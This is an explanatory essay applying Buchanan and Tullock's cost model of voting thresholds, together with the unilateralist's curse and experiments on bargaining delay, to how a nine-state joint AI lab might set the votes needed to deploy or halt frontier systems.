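# Decision costs and external costs in setting thresholds to deploy or halt frontier AI

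## What are the two costs, and how do they set a voting threshold?

A voting threshold is the number or share of votes that a decision needs in order to pass. Choosing one means trading off two kinds of cost. A low threshold lets a group act quickly, but the group will sometimes act against the wishes of members who lose the vote. With a high threshold this seldom happens, but agreement takes longer and may never come. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argued in *The Calculus of Consent* that a group should choose the threshold that minimises the sum of the two costs.

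The argument applies to any group that votes, including a joint AI lab, meaning a project to develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) that several states own and govern together by voting. European governments have begun to set up something close to this. On 2 December 2026 the Élysée announced the European Future AI Lab, a European public-private research venture, in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at over €1 billion and its start in the second quarter of 2027. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a more ambitious design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would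 have nine founding states: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

Suppose a lab has nine member states. Forethought would weight votes by investment, but one vote each keeps the arithmetic simple. The lab has trained a new system, and the members vote for deployment, which means putting the system into use inside or outside the lab. Some months later, a few members see signs of trouble and propose a halt, which means stopping a training run or a deployed system that would otherwise continue. Each decision could require a simple majority of five votes, a two-thirds supermajority (a threshold above one half) of six, or unanimity. A state that fears a rash deployment will want a high threshold for deploying. It is much less clear whether it should want a high threshold for halting, because the system keeps running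 while the members argue.

### The authors and their question

James Buchanan, later a Nobel laureate, and Gordon Tullock worked together at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. Their book helped create public choice, the field that studies politics with the tools of economics. The preface gives Tullock the main credit for the model in chapter 6, the part of the book that matters for the lab.

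Buchanan and Tullock asked which voting rules a rational individual would choose for a group he belongs to, knowing he will have to live with the results. They were not trying to write an ideal constitution. By a constitution they meant rules that people agree on in advance and then act within, so a joint AI lab's constitution is its founding treaty. All the costs in the model are those that one member expects to bear, and the argument does not depend on any notion of the common good.

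Buchanan and Tullock write about individual people. Applying their argument to states means treating each government as a single decision-maker with settled interests, which is a common simplification. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014) likewise see the main difficulty for such organizations as making collective decisions efficient while protecting each member's legitimate interests. They call external costs "exploitation costs" and also expect them to fall, and decision costs to rise, as the required supermajority grows.

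### External cost

An external cost, in the original definition, is a cost that a person expects to bear because of the actions of others, over which he has no direct control. Buchanan and Tullock start with private behaviour, such as a neighbour's factory producing smoke, which collective action may reduce. But a group that votes can also impose external costs, such as a tax that a person's neighbours pass over his objections, and the model concerns costs of this second kind. For a member of the lab, external cost is the loss they expect from collective decisions made against their wishes.

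N is the number of members, D is the threshold in votes, and E(D) is the external cost that one member expects under that threshold. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of the book, traces E(D) as D goes from 1 to N.

At D = 1, any single member can commit the whole group. The chapter's example is a town where any resident can order road repairs and the property tax adjusts to pay for them. A resident who orders repairs to his own street enjoys most of the benefit and pays a sliver of the bill, so he orders too many, and so does everybody else. In the lab, any one of the nine states could order a deployment. The state with the most to gain would weigh its whole gain against its own share of the risk, and the other eight would carry the rest. (This is worse for the others than giving one named state sole authority, since then only one state could do it to them.)

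At D = 2, a member expects fewer decisions that run against it, because each decision now has to suit two states. The external cost, E(D), keeps falling as D rises, but some remains as long as any member can be outvoted. With a threshold of D votes, a proposal can pass over the objections of up to N − D members. Among the nine members, that means four can be outvoted when a decision needs five votes, two when it needs seven, and one when it needs eight. E(D) reaches zero only at unanimity, because a member with a veto will not consent to its own loss.

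External cost is normally expected to fall as the voting threshold rises, but how far it falls at each step is an empirical question. *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013) presents a formal version of the model in which external cost can rise over part of the range. External cost is zero at unanimity only if one leaves out the cost to a state that wants a decision and cannot get one, since a veto protects states only from decisions they dislike.

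### Decision cost

Decision cost is the time, effort, concessions and delay that a member expects reaching agreement to involve. It excludes the work of making up one's own mind, which a member would have to do under any rule. We write it as A(D), with A for agreement. A(D) rises with D because more members have to agree, and Buchanan and Tullock expected it to rise faster and faster as D approaches N.

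Their reason is that a higher threshold gives each voter more bargaining power. Suppose that a deployment needs five votes of nine, and that one of the five states in favour demands a much larger share of the lab's computing capacity in return for its vote. The others can replace it with any of the four states outside the coalition, so no state gains much by making such a demand. At a threshold of eight there is only one possible replacement, and at nine there is none, so the others need every state's consent. Holding out, which means withholding a needed vote to extract concessions, then becomes a sensible strategy for everyone. Buchanan and Tullock thought that such a rule would reward the most stubborn and unreasonable voters, and that in groups of substantial size the cost of bargaining "might approach infinity".

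They reached that figure by including the value of failed bargains in decision cost. This matters for a lab, where the main cost of a deadlock may well be whatever the members wanted to do and could not, rather than the diplomats' time. They also allowed that unanimity need not have a very high decision cost in small groups. Nine is a small group compared with a legislature, so settling how steep the curve is for the lab takes evidence on bargaining as well as the model.

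N − D is both the number of members a winning coalition can override and the number of spare partners it can turn to when one of its own holds out. Lowering the threshold D by one vote therefore makes each member easier to replace but also easier to overrule, and no choice of D avoids this tradeoff.

### The threshold with the lowest total

The rest is addition. A member should prefer the threshold at which

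E(D) + A(D)

is smallest. Because a lab of nine has only nine possible thresholds, the member can work upwards one vote at a time and stop when the next vote costs more in bargaining and delay than it saves in unwelcome decisions. To take invented figures, suppose that going from six votes to seven would spare a state 3 units of expected loss and add 2 units of decision cost. Seven is better than six. If going from seven to eight would spare it 1 unit and add 4, and nine would be dearer still, the state should settle on seven.

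Without decision costs, this procedure would always end at unanimity. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the book's seventh chapter, supports this with an argument about compensation. If a proposal creates more gain than loss, those who gain can pay those who lose and still come out ahead, so everyone can vote for it. If they cannot afford to pay, the proposal was not worth passing. On this view, the only good reason to require less than unanimity is that full agreement takes too much bargaining. A member accepts a lower threshold, knowing that some measures will pass that leave it worse off, because it expects to lose less from those measures than from bargaining.

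The total also affects whether a state should join the lab. A state that stays out still faces costs from what others do with AI, and Buchanan and Tullock would have it compare those costs with E(D) + A(D) under the proposed voting rule. Typically, a range of thresholds is acceptable. If the threshold is too low, the state expects to lose so many votes that it does better alone, and if it is too high, the lab decides so little, with such high decision costs, that joining is not worthwhile.

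### The constitutional stage

The argument so far depends heavily on the members choosing D before they know which decisions it will govern, at what Buchanan and Tullock call the constitutional stage. A state that already knows it will oppose the next deployment will want to require nine votes for it, and a state that knows it will propose the deployment will want to require as few as possible. Both states would then be bargaining over that deployment instead of weighing the two costs.

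A state that signs the treaty years ahead does not know whether it will be pressing for release or for more tests, or which systems the lab will build. It can expect to win some votes and lose others, so it has to weigh its own gains from the votes it wins against its own losses from the votes it loses. No one has to compare one state's welfare with another's, which economists are reluctant to do. Since every member is in much the same position, they may agree unanimously to be bound by less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who discuss the rules of a game before the cards are dealt. No player can tell which rule will favour his own hand, so each has reason to want rules that make for a good game.

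Members may still disagree at this stage because their estimates of the two costs will differ. But their disagreement is about how rules work, and they can narrow it through argument. To gain from a self-serving rule, a state would have to foresee the issues and their likely outcomes, find a rule that served it better across all the decisions, and persuade everyone else to accept it.

A group needs a rule for choosing its rules, then a rule for choosing that one, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock avoid this regress by assuming unanimity at the constitutional stage. This assumption is more realistic for states than for citizens, because no state enters a treaty without its own consent. They also say that their analysis has little relevance where members can predict lasting coalitions and one coalition already holds a clear advantage. That situation is harder to rule out, because a country with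 a long lead in AI may know quite well which side it will be on.

### Different decisions and the simple majority

Each kind of decision has its own pair of cost curves, so a rational member will usually want different thresholds for different kinds. Buchanan and Tullock contrast decisions that could take away property or basic rights with most ordinary public business. In the first kind, external cost stays high until the threshold is close to unanimity, and a member will accept a lot of bargaining in exchange for protection. Their example is a change to the permitted use of a plot of land, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. In the second kind, such as fire safety or mosquito control, a member can lose a vote without losing much, so a lower threshold is better. The damage a member fears also depends on other arrangements. If a lab's rules required it to share gains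 widely and compensate members who lose, each state would have less to fear from losing a vote and could accept a lower threshold.

Existing organisations vary their thresholds by subject. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the International Monetary Fund requires 70 per cent of votes for investment decisions and 85 per cent for amendments to its rules, and the strictest thresholds generally apply to money, security and amendments. This is roughly what the model predicts, but it is weak confirmation because the same rough survey describes many of these rules as the odd results of particular negotiations.

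The lab needs to calculate its voting thresholds for deployment and halting separately, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equal. A state that votes against deployment and loses has to live with a system it thinks dangerous, while a state that votes against a halt and loses gives up a system it wanted to keep. Delay also has different consequences in each case.

There is also no reason to expect that number to be five. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing in their analysis that favours a simple majority over the thresholds on either side of it. A simple majority would be special only if one of the two cost curves bent sharply at one half, and they left it to defenders of majority rule to show that one does. The economist Dennis Mueller later suggested a possible bend, which Dougherty and colleagues illustrate with an example. Suppose 40 votes out of 100 are enough to pass a measure.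 A tax for street repairs passes with 43 votes, and then a motion to repeal it passes with 45. Any threshold of half or less allows this kind of reversal, so decision cost jumps once the threshold falls to half, and the lowest total cost will typically be at a simple majority.

Dougherty and colleagues reply that the contradiction arises only if the same low threshold works in both directions. Four of the nine justices on the United States Supreme Court can decide that the Court will hear a case, but the other five cannot use that rule to undo the decision, because it applies only to taking a case up. A joint lab with nine members could avoid Mueller's stalemate in the same way, by letting four members halt a system but requiring at least six votes to restart it. The other five members could not then undo the halt on their own.

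## How far does a higher threshold protect members who oppose a deployment?

A state that votes against a deployment and loses can still be harmed by the system in several ways. Criminals or a hostile government may use it to break into computer networks or to help design a weapon, and they can attack a state that voted no as easily as one that voted yes. The system may cause accidents by acting in ways its developers never intended, for instance while running part of a power grid. It can also do harm while working as planned. If companies in some member states can use it to do the work of another member's workers more cheaply, that member loses jobs and tax revenue. If it improves one state's weapons, its neighbours become less secure.

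Buchanan and Tullock note in *The Rule of Unanimity* that an outvoted minority can neither prevent a decision that harms it nor claim compensation. A treaty could give the minority a right to compensation, and this would work for some losses. For example, the states that gain from a deployment could pay to retrain displaced workers. Other losses are much harder to compensate. A state that suffers a cyberattack may never find out whether the attacker used the deployed system. Military disadvantage is relative, so a payment that restored the balance would also remove the advantage that made the deployment attractive to the other side. Compensation may fall due years later, when the deployment has strengthened the states that owe it and the harmed state cannot make them pay. People who have died cannot be compensated, and the damage from a large enough disaster could exceed what the states that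 gained are able to pay.

Some deployments are also hard to undo. A lab can switch off a system that runs only on its own computers, but it has almost no chance of recalling one that others have downloaded. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recall a release that was similarly hard to reverse. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. He expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

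### When any one member may deploy

Austin needed nobody's permission, and many other people could have done what he did. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the problem that arises when each of several parties can take a step that affects them all. In one of their examples, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and releases them, lowering the temperature for everyone.

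The town whose residents could each order road repairs had a problem of self-interest. The curse arises even if every party cares only about the common good. Write V for the true value of a deployment, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each state estimates V with some random error and deploys if its estimate comes out positive. Let p be the chance that one state, looking at a harmful system, wrongly arrives at a positive estimate. All N states avoid the mistake with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them makes it, and deploys, is

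1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and they look at the case where V is −1. A single state then misjudges the system about 16 per cent of the time. With four states able to act alone, the chance that one of them deploys is already about a half, and for a lab of nine the formula gives 79 per cent. None of the nine has to be reckless or biased for this to happen. The most optimistic state decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the further its most optimistic member is likely to be from the truth. (Auctions have the same problem: the winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the object is worth.)

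A state that understood the unilateralist's curse could correct for it by asking what the system is worth, assuming every other state has decided against deploying it. If good and harmful systems are equally common, two states reasoning this way should each deploy only if their own estimate of the system's value is above 0.54, and four states only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real decision-makers can usually manage this calculation, but a voting rule gives much the same protection without it.

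Under a threshold of two, two states have to make the mistake, and the chance of deploying the harmful system falls from 79 to 43 per cent. Requiring a third vote lowers it to 16 per cent, a fourth to 4 and a fifth to less than 1, so the first few added votes account for nearly all of the reduction. Bostrom and colleagues likewise found that majority voting among five parties did almost as well as perfect knowledge of the true value, because the result then depends on the middle estimate instead of the highest.

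All this assumes that the states make mistakes independently, but in a joint lab they may not. If all nine rely on the same safety tests, a flaw in the tests will mislead them all. In the extreme case, they share every error and the chance of deploying the harmful system is 16 per cent at every threshold from one to nine, so requiring more votes adds no protection against error. A lab that wants its supermajority to catch mistakes could have some members run their own tests.

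States also vote no because a deployment is bad for them in particular. Dougherty and colleagues simulate such conflicts of interest with 100 voters in three groups: 35 who tend to lose from a proposal, 30 who tend to break even and 35 who tend to gain. For a voter who does not know which group he will be in, the external cost stays roughly constant until the threshold reaches about 45 votes, falls steeply between 45 and 55, and is close to zero after that, so requiring unanimity gains him almost nothing. With nine voters the fall would be more gradual, but the overall pattern should be the same.

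Voters who know that they belong to the losing group expect larger losses at low thresholds, but in most of the cases that Dougherty and colleagues examine, this makes little difference to the threshold they should prefer. Small dissident groups are one exception. A lab with nine members could easily contain such a group, for example two states that distrust the project's whole direction and usually vote together. Those two states cannot be sure of blocking a deployment unless the threshold is at least eight votes.

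Raising the threshold can even leave the losing members worse off. In the simulations, this happens when the group votes on a series of proposals, each better for some members and worse for others than the one before. A low threshold lets an early, fairly mild version pass, while a middling one blocks every proposal until later in the series, when the losses to those left out have grown. Something similar could happen in the lab if the supporters of a deployment had five votes, needed a sixth, and won it by promising a hesitant member exclusive use of the system in some market. The three remaining states might well have preferred the original plan.

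### Harm that no threshold prevents

Even unanimity protects only the states that have a vote. A lab with nine member states leaves out more than 180 others, all of which can be affected by misuse, accidents and economic disruption. The nine could agree unanimously on a deployment that benefits each of them at everyone else's expense. The economist Geoffrey Brennan makes a similar point about markets in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013). Two parties may freely agree to a bargain that imposes an involuntary loss on a third, so their agreement is not the same as unanimity among all citizens.

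Bostrom and colleagues imagine three parties who are able to act, two of them in favour, and millions of other people who would feel the effects and nearly all think it a bad idea. They leave open whether everyone affected should have a vote, though that might seem morally better. They also suspect that a vote confined to those able to act will lean towards action, since some people are unable to act only because they thought it unwise and never prepared for it. The same concern applies to a joint AI lab, because the states most worried about frontier AI may be the least willing to help pay for it, and would then have no say in how the lab uses it.

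States outside the lab can also deploy systems of their own. If a lab has a very strict threshold, a less careful rival may release a similar system first, and the lab's members then face much of the harm they had voted to avoid. Members can also ignore the vote themselves. Bostrom and colleagues describe a nation that takes part in a vote on cooling the planet while fully intending to go ahead whatever the result, and they suggest that the others might be justified in excluding it. If each of the nine members holds a working copy of the lab's system and would use it without permission, any one of them can deploy it, whatever threshold the treaty sets.

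The harm considered so far falls on states that voted no or had no vote. A catastrophe would also harm the states that voted yes, which gives them a reason to be careful, but not always enough of one to protect the others. Suppose that a deployment is worth 10 to each of five states and carries a risk of accident with an expected loss of 6 for each of the nine. The five each come out 4 ahead and vote for it, because they fully count the danger to themselves but ignore the danger to the other four, who lose 6 each. The net gains come to 20 and the losses to 24, so the lab as a whole is worse off by 4. The proposal passes if it needs five votes but fails if it needs six.

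If the same risk carried an expected loss of 12 for each state, nobody would vote for the deployment except by mistake. The members' interests would no longer conflict, and a higher threshold would serve them all equally, as a check on each other's judgement. But the check is imperfect even when all nine votes are required, because unanimity prevents only the losses that at least one member foresees. The argument that a state with a veto will never consent to its own loss assumes that the state can see the loss coming. In the model that Dougherty and colleagues use, people vote according to what they expect to gain, which can differ from what they actually gain or lose.

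### Is the external cost zero at unanimity?

Even if every state judges its own interests correctly, unanimity may still leave some external costs. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, disputed Buchanan and Tullock's claim that it removes them all, arguing that no voting rule can free people from the power of others in this way. A government that does nothing has also chosen a policy, and those who wanted something else have to live under it. One could try to protect them too by requiring unanimous consent for keeping things as they are, but Rae observed that a group might then reject both changing its policy and keeping it.

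If eight of the nine states vote to deploy a system and the ninth vetoes it, the ninth avoids a deployment it feared, but the other eight are left with an outcome they voted against. By the definition Buchanan and Tullock started from, this also looks like an external cost, because the eight bear it through another state's action, over which they have no direct control. The cost of inaction, which is the loss a member bears when a decision it wanted fails to pass, rises with the threshold and is highest at unanimity, where the external cost is supposed to vanish.

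A rule that makes change difficult also favours whoever is content with the status quo. Rae remarks that under unanimity he could keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child went unfed. He also cites Alexander Hamilton's warning that a foreign ally who wanted a war to continue could more easily use bribes to prevent peace if peace required a two-thirds vote rather than a simple majority. Unanimity would make this easier still, because a rival power that wanted to hold back a joint AI lab would need to win over only one member.

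Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, trace the difficulty to the default, the option that wins if no other gets enough votes. A supermajority rule normally applies its higher threshold to only one option, so deploying might need seven votes of nine while not deploying can win with three. Goodin and List prove that no rule can provide more than two of three things a group might want: a veto for minorities, the same test for both options, and a guarantee that the option with more votes never merely ties. Some committees can give up the third and leave a question open, but a lab has to either run a system or not run it. It can treat the two options alike, which leads to simple majority, or it can give minorities a veto, and then it has to choose a default and defend the choice.

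A presumption against deployment may be easy to defend. Most people accept the presumption of innocence in criminal trials, and a lab might have equally good reasons to presume against deployment, for instance if unwanted deployments tend to do more damage than missed ones. But a state that argues this is comparing the sizes of two losses, so it has already conceded that the harm from inaction counts.

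### How often a member gets its way

A state that gave equal weight to both kinds of disappointment, supporting a motion that fails and opposing one that passes, would choose simple majority. Rae proposed this result some years before his attack on unanimity, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. The result applies to a typical committee member who does not know his future preferences and assumes that everyone votes independently. Simple majority is the only rule that minimises his chance of being disappointed in either way.

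With nine states, raising the threshold from five votes to six changes the result only when exactly five states vote yes. The motion then fails instead of passing, which disappoints five states and spares four. Raising it from four to five matters only when exactly four vote yes, and this disappoints four and spares five. A state that is equally likely to be any of the nine should therefore prefer a threshold of five. If each state is as likely to vote yes as no, a typical member is on the losing side in 36 per cent of votes at a threshold of five, 45 per cent at seven and almost exactly 50 per cent at nine. Under unanimity nearly every motion fails, so a state rarely gets its way unless it votes no.

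Buchanan and Tullock had asked defenders of majority rule to show a bend in the cost curves at one half, and the Rae–Taylor result comes close to showing one. But its assumptions may not hold. If five of the nine states nearly always vote together, the other four are not typical members and would be foolish to accept a threshold of five. A state that opposes a dangerous system and is outvoted may also lose far more than a state that has to do without a useful one.

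The same argument can take account of unequal losses. Let L be what an unwanted deployment costs a state that opposed it, and G what a blocked deployment costs a state that wanted it. Raising the threshold from D to D + 1 spares N − D states a loss of L and costs D states a loss of G, so it is worth doing as long as

(N − D) × L > D × G.

If L and G are equal, the lab of nine should still set its threshold at five. If an unwanted deployment is three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold should be seven, and if it is ten times as bad, nine. These figures leave out the cost of bargaining, which would lower them. But they show that the dispute between Rae and the defenders of unanimity depends on the ratio of L to G, which evidence can help estimate. That ratio will surely differ between a translation tool and a system that can design pathogens.

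### Paying for consent

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock write that a group that fails to carry out a worthwhile joint project leaves an external cost in place, in the sense of a benefit forgone. They argue that this would never happen if members could bargain freely. Suppose that a new medical system is worth 4 to each of eight members but would cost the ninth 10 by ruining its pharmaceutical industry. If each of the eight pays the ninth 1.5, the ninth receives 12 and comes out 2 ahead, the eight are each 2.5 ahead, and the vote is unanimous. If the eight could not have afforded to compensate the ninth, the veto would, on this view, have done no harm.

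The lab would sometimes not need to pay anyone, because nobody stands to lose. Rae points out that this must be rare in a large society, because if each of a thousand citizens has an independent 1 per cent chance of being harmed, the chance that a measure harms no one is practically nil. For a group of nine states, that chance is 91 per cent, or 39 per cent if each state's chance of harm is one in ten, so it is much more reasonable to require unanimity from nine states than from a nation.

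Relying on side payments answers Rae's objection to unanimity, but it also removes the reason for preferring unanimity to other thresholds. *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) shows that if members can pay each other and bargaining costs nothing, the voting rule has no effect on the final outcome. Under a threshold of five, for example, the ninth state could pay others to vote against a deployment whose harm to it exceeded the benefit to them. Once bargaining has a cost, however, a unanimity rule can defeat a measure that every member favours in principle.

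The threshold still determines who has to pay. If nine votes are needed, the states that want a deployment must pay those that fear it to consent, whereas if five are enough, the states that fear it must pay to prevent it. This may matter little to a rich state but could be decisive for a poor one, because what a state can offer depends on its wealth as well as on how much it stands to gain or lose.

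Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, attacked the standard by which Buchanan and Tullock judge a rule. According to Dougherty and colleagues, he argued for the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. By this test, the medical system is worth deploying even if the ninth state is never compensated, because the total gain is 32 and the loss is 10. If a unanimity rule blocks it because negotiations broke down or never started, the group misses a net gain of 22. The criterion and the unanimity rule favour the same deployments when bargaining is free, but not when it is expensive.

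A payment that is never made does little for the state that loses. A member might still accept the criterion at the constitutional stage, betting that it will gain more than it loses over many deployments. That bet is reasonable when decisions are frequent and the stakes are modest, but not for a state that expects to lose most of the time, or where a single deployment could do damage that no later gains would make up for. The criterion also requires someone to weigh one state's gains against another's losses, which Buchanan and Tullock designed their approach to avoid.

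Tullock (1975) replied to Rae the same year in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"*. He cites work on income transfers that the people paying for them would also accept, which suggests that a unanimity rule need not prevent redistribution. He adds that transfers in modern welfare states go mostly from one part of the middle class to another, with comparatively little passing from the rich to the poor, so the case that majority rule helps the poor is weaker than its supporters suppose. He also notes that where people's private dealings have only trivial effects on others, which he thinks is usual, markets come close to an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

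If a vote fails and people are left to their private arrangements, little is lost as long as those arrangements work well. Tullock may be right about most market transactions, but frontier AI is close to the worst case for his argument. If the lab fails to agree and its members or their rivals go ahead separately, the effects on others could be very large.

### A member denied a deployment it wanted

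A member with too few doctors may want the medical system badly. The argument for side payments is strongest if the objector fears only for its pharmaceutical industry, because the loss is then financial and the eight members in favor can cover it. They have good reason to try, as long as the bargaining costs don't exceed the value of the deployment.

Suppose the ninth state objects because the same system could help someone design a pathogen, and it would not accept any sum the others could raise. A defender of unanimity will say the rule has worked as intended, because the objector expects to lose more than the other eight together would gain. For Rae, patients who die because they lack the system also bear the consequences of a decision they had no power to change, and no one proposes to compensate them. Both descriptions are accurate, and which should carry more weight depends on how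 large and how likely each harm is, but a veto counts the same whether the danger is grave or slight.

The objector may also be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one party can block an action, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, and the most pessimistic estimate decides. Their figures also apply to the lab of nine. The table below assumes that the harmful system has a true value of −1, the beneficial one has a true value of +1, and the states' errors are independent.

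| Votes needed to deploy | Chance of deploying the harmful system | Chance of blocking the beneficial system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 7 | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 43% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 79% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to nine removes a small remaining chance of deploying the harmful system and creates a large chance of losing the beneficial one. That can still be worthwhile if the harmful system is catastrophic, but the member without enough doctors loses a great deal. Side payments may not help here, because a state that overestimates the danger will also ask too much for its consent. Dougherty and colleagues also found that when one group of voters systematically misjudged proposals, high thresholds blocked measures that would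 have left everyone better off, because those thresholds are more sensitive to the errors of a few.

How much a member loses when it is denied a deployment depends on what else it can do. When a town votes down street repairs, a resident can still pay to have his own stretch of road mended. A state has no such alternative if it closed its national AI programme to join the lab and the treaty forbids it to build or deploy anything comparable. For that state a failed vote is as binding as a successful one, and Rae's objection applies in full. The treaty could let members deploy systems on their own after losing a vote, which would spare them most of the cost of inaction, but the most optimistic state would then again decide for all nine.

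## How much bargaining and delay does a higher threshold cause?

The eight states that wanted the medical system could have compensated the ninth, but all nine would first have had to agree on the payment. The system was worth 4 to each of the eight and would have left the ninth worse off by 10, so any total payment between 10 and 32 would have left nobody worse off. The ninth would have asked for close to 32, and the eight would have offered close to 10.

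In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, chapter 8 of their book, Buchanan and Tullock call this gap the bargaining range and say it is the source of decision costs. Each party hides how much it wants the deal, hoping to keep more of the gain. The ninth state exaggerates the damage to its pharmaceutical industry, and each of the other eight plays down its need for the system so that it pays less of the bill. This haggling creates no value, because whatever one state gains, another loses. Looking back, all nine could see they would have done better to settle at once, but haggling was rational for each of them at the time.

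Buchanan and Tullock thought that rational parties would eventually reach agreement, since the gain remains available until they do. This is less certain with frontier AI, because a system that was valuable in January may be out of date by June.

### Holding out

Under unanimity, each member's consent is worth the group's entire gain, because nobody gets anything without it. When only two parties bargain, each knows that refusing would forfeit its own share. In a group of nine, a state that refuses can reason that another might have refused anyway, so it feels less responsible for the failure and concedes more slowly. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected decision costs under unanimity to rise at an increasing rate as a group grows.

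They distinguished this from the cost of getting the same number of votes from a larger group. A lab with five member states that requires unanimity and a lab with nine that requires five votes both need five states to agree, but only in the larger lab can other states replace a supporter who asks for too much. The chapter's example is a zoning rule under which the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property can block a change in how someone uses a plot. An owner offered reasonable compensation will hesitate to refuse it, because he would get nothing if too few neighbours joined his protest. If the rule required everyone's consent, he could hold out for the entire gain from the change.

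How hard people bargain also depends on how well they know each other. Buchanan and Tullock expected members of a mixed group to be more stubborn because they are unsure of one another's wishes and bargaining skill. Members of mixed groups also have the most to fear from losing a vote, so they want a high threshold even though it would cause them the most bargaining and delay. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are all wealthy democracies. Adding China to the lab would give every member more reason to want a veto, but it would also make agreement under those vetoes slower and harder to reach.

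### More votes or tougher members

A higher threshold can slow a group down because more members have to agree, and it may also make each member harder to please. To isolate the first effect, suppose that one of the nine states proposes a deployment on certain terms, and that each of the other eight accepts with the same probability, independently of the rest.

| Votes needed | Chance of passing if each accepts 90% of the time | Chance of passing if each accepts 80% of the time |
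|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99% | 99% |
| 6 | over 99% | 94% |
| 7 | 96% | 80% |
| 8 | 81% | 50% |
| 9 | 43% | 17% |

If nobody changes their behaviour, going from seven votes to nine cuts the chance of passing at the first attempt from 96 to 43 per cent. If having a veto also makes the states less willing to accept a proposal, so that each accepts 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, the chance drops to 17 per cent. But a veto could just as well make them more willing. Miller and Vanberg (2013) point out in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* that a member may be readier to accept an offer when its own refusal would certainly sink the proposal. Whether people hold out more under unanimity is therefore a question for experiments.

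### Three players and £20

Miller and Vanberg used a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn devised in 1989 to study bargaining in legislatures. A group has a sum of money to divide. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. If enough players accept, the money is divided as proposed and the game ends. Otherwise the sum shrinks, to represent what a group loses while it argues, and a new round begins.

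With three players and a sum that shrinks by 10 per cent, a player who rejects an offer can expect on average a third of the remaining 90 per cent, which is 30 per cent of the original. He should therefore accept 30 per cent or more now. Under majority rule, the proposer needs one partner, so he offers one player 30 per cent, gives the other nothing and keeps 70. Under unanimity he has to offer both of them 30 and keeps 40. The first proposal passes either way, so perfectly rational players would lose nothing to delay under either rule. (In a lab of nine with the same shrinkage, each vote would cost the proposer 10 per cent of the gain. It would keep 60 per cent if it needed five votes including its own, and 20 per cent if it needed nine.)

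In an experiment with 48 Oxford students, requiring unanimity delayed agreement more often than majority rule did. The students played fifteen times in groups of three, with changing partners, and each group had £20 to divide. Half played under majority rule and half under unanimity. In the first round, 87 per cent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity.

Part of this gap arose because players were tougher under unanimity. When an offer was better than 31 per cent, about nine in ten accepted it under both rules. But when it was at the level where, in theory, a player should be indifferent between accepting and rejecting, 48 per cent rejected it under majority rule and 64 per cent under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg suggest that players under majority rule are afraid the next proposer will leave them out, a fear that players with a veto don't have.

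In the 22 cases with data on the following round, players with a veto who had rejected an average of 28 per cent then received offers averaging 32 per cent. But the delay had cut the sum to be shared from £20 to £18, so the average offer rose by 16 pence, from £5.60 to £5.76, while the group lost £2.

The extra delay under unanimity came with more equal proposals. Under majority rule, more than three-quarters of the proposals in the last ten games gave one player nothing, while under unanimity almost every proposal gave each player at least 30 per cent. The delay also cost little at these failure rates. Failed first rounds destroyed an average of about 26 pence of the £20 per game under majority rule and 60 pence under unanimity, a difference of roughly 11 pence per player. A risk-averse player who did not know whether he would be left out might gladly pay that for a veto, but he would be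 less willing if each failed round destroyed half the money.

### Larger groups and unequal members

In Miller and Vanberg's next experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), each failed round did destroy half the money. It compared groups of three with groups of seven, using 101 participants. With three players, 88 per cent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 74 per cent under unanimity. With seven, the figures were 75 and 67 per cent. Larger groups failed more often under both rules, as Buchanan and Tullock had expected. They had not expected that requiring unanimity would lower the pass rate no more in larger groups than in smaller ones.

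The toughness effect mostly disappeared as well. Players in groups of three were still more likely to reject a low offer under unanimity, by at least one definition of a low offer. But once Miller and Vanberg accounted for what each player was offered across all the groups, they found no general tendency to reject offers more often under unanimity. In groups of seven with a veto, players other than the proposer accepted 91 per cent of the time, but a third of proposals still failed because all six had to accept. Proposers under unanimity also asked for more in larger groups, from 1.07 times an equal share with three players to 1.28 times with seven. A lab of nine is closer to the groups of seven, so most of its delay under unanimity would probably come from needing so many members to agree, and less from any one member being determined to hold out.

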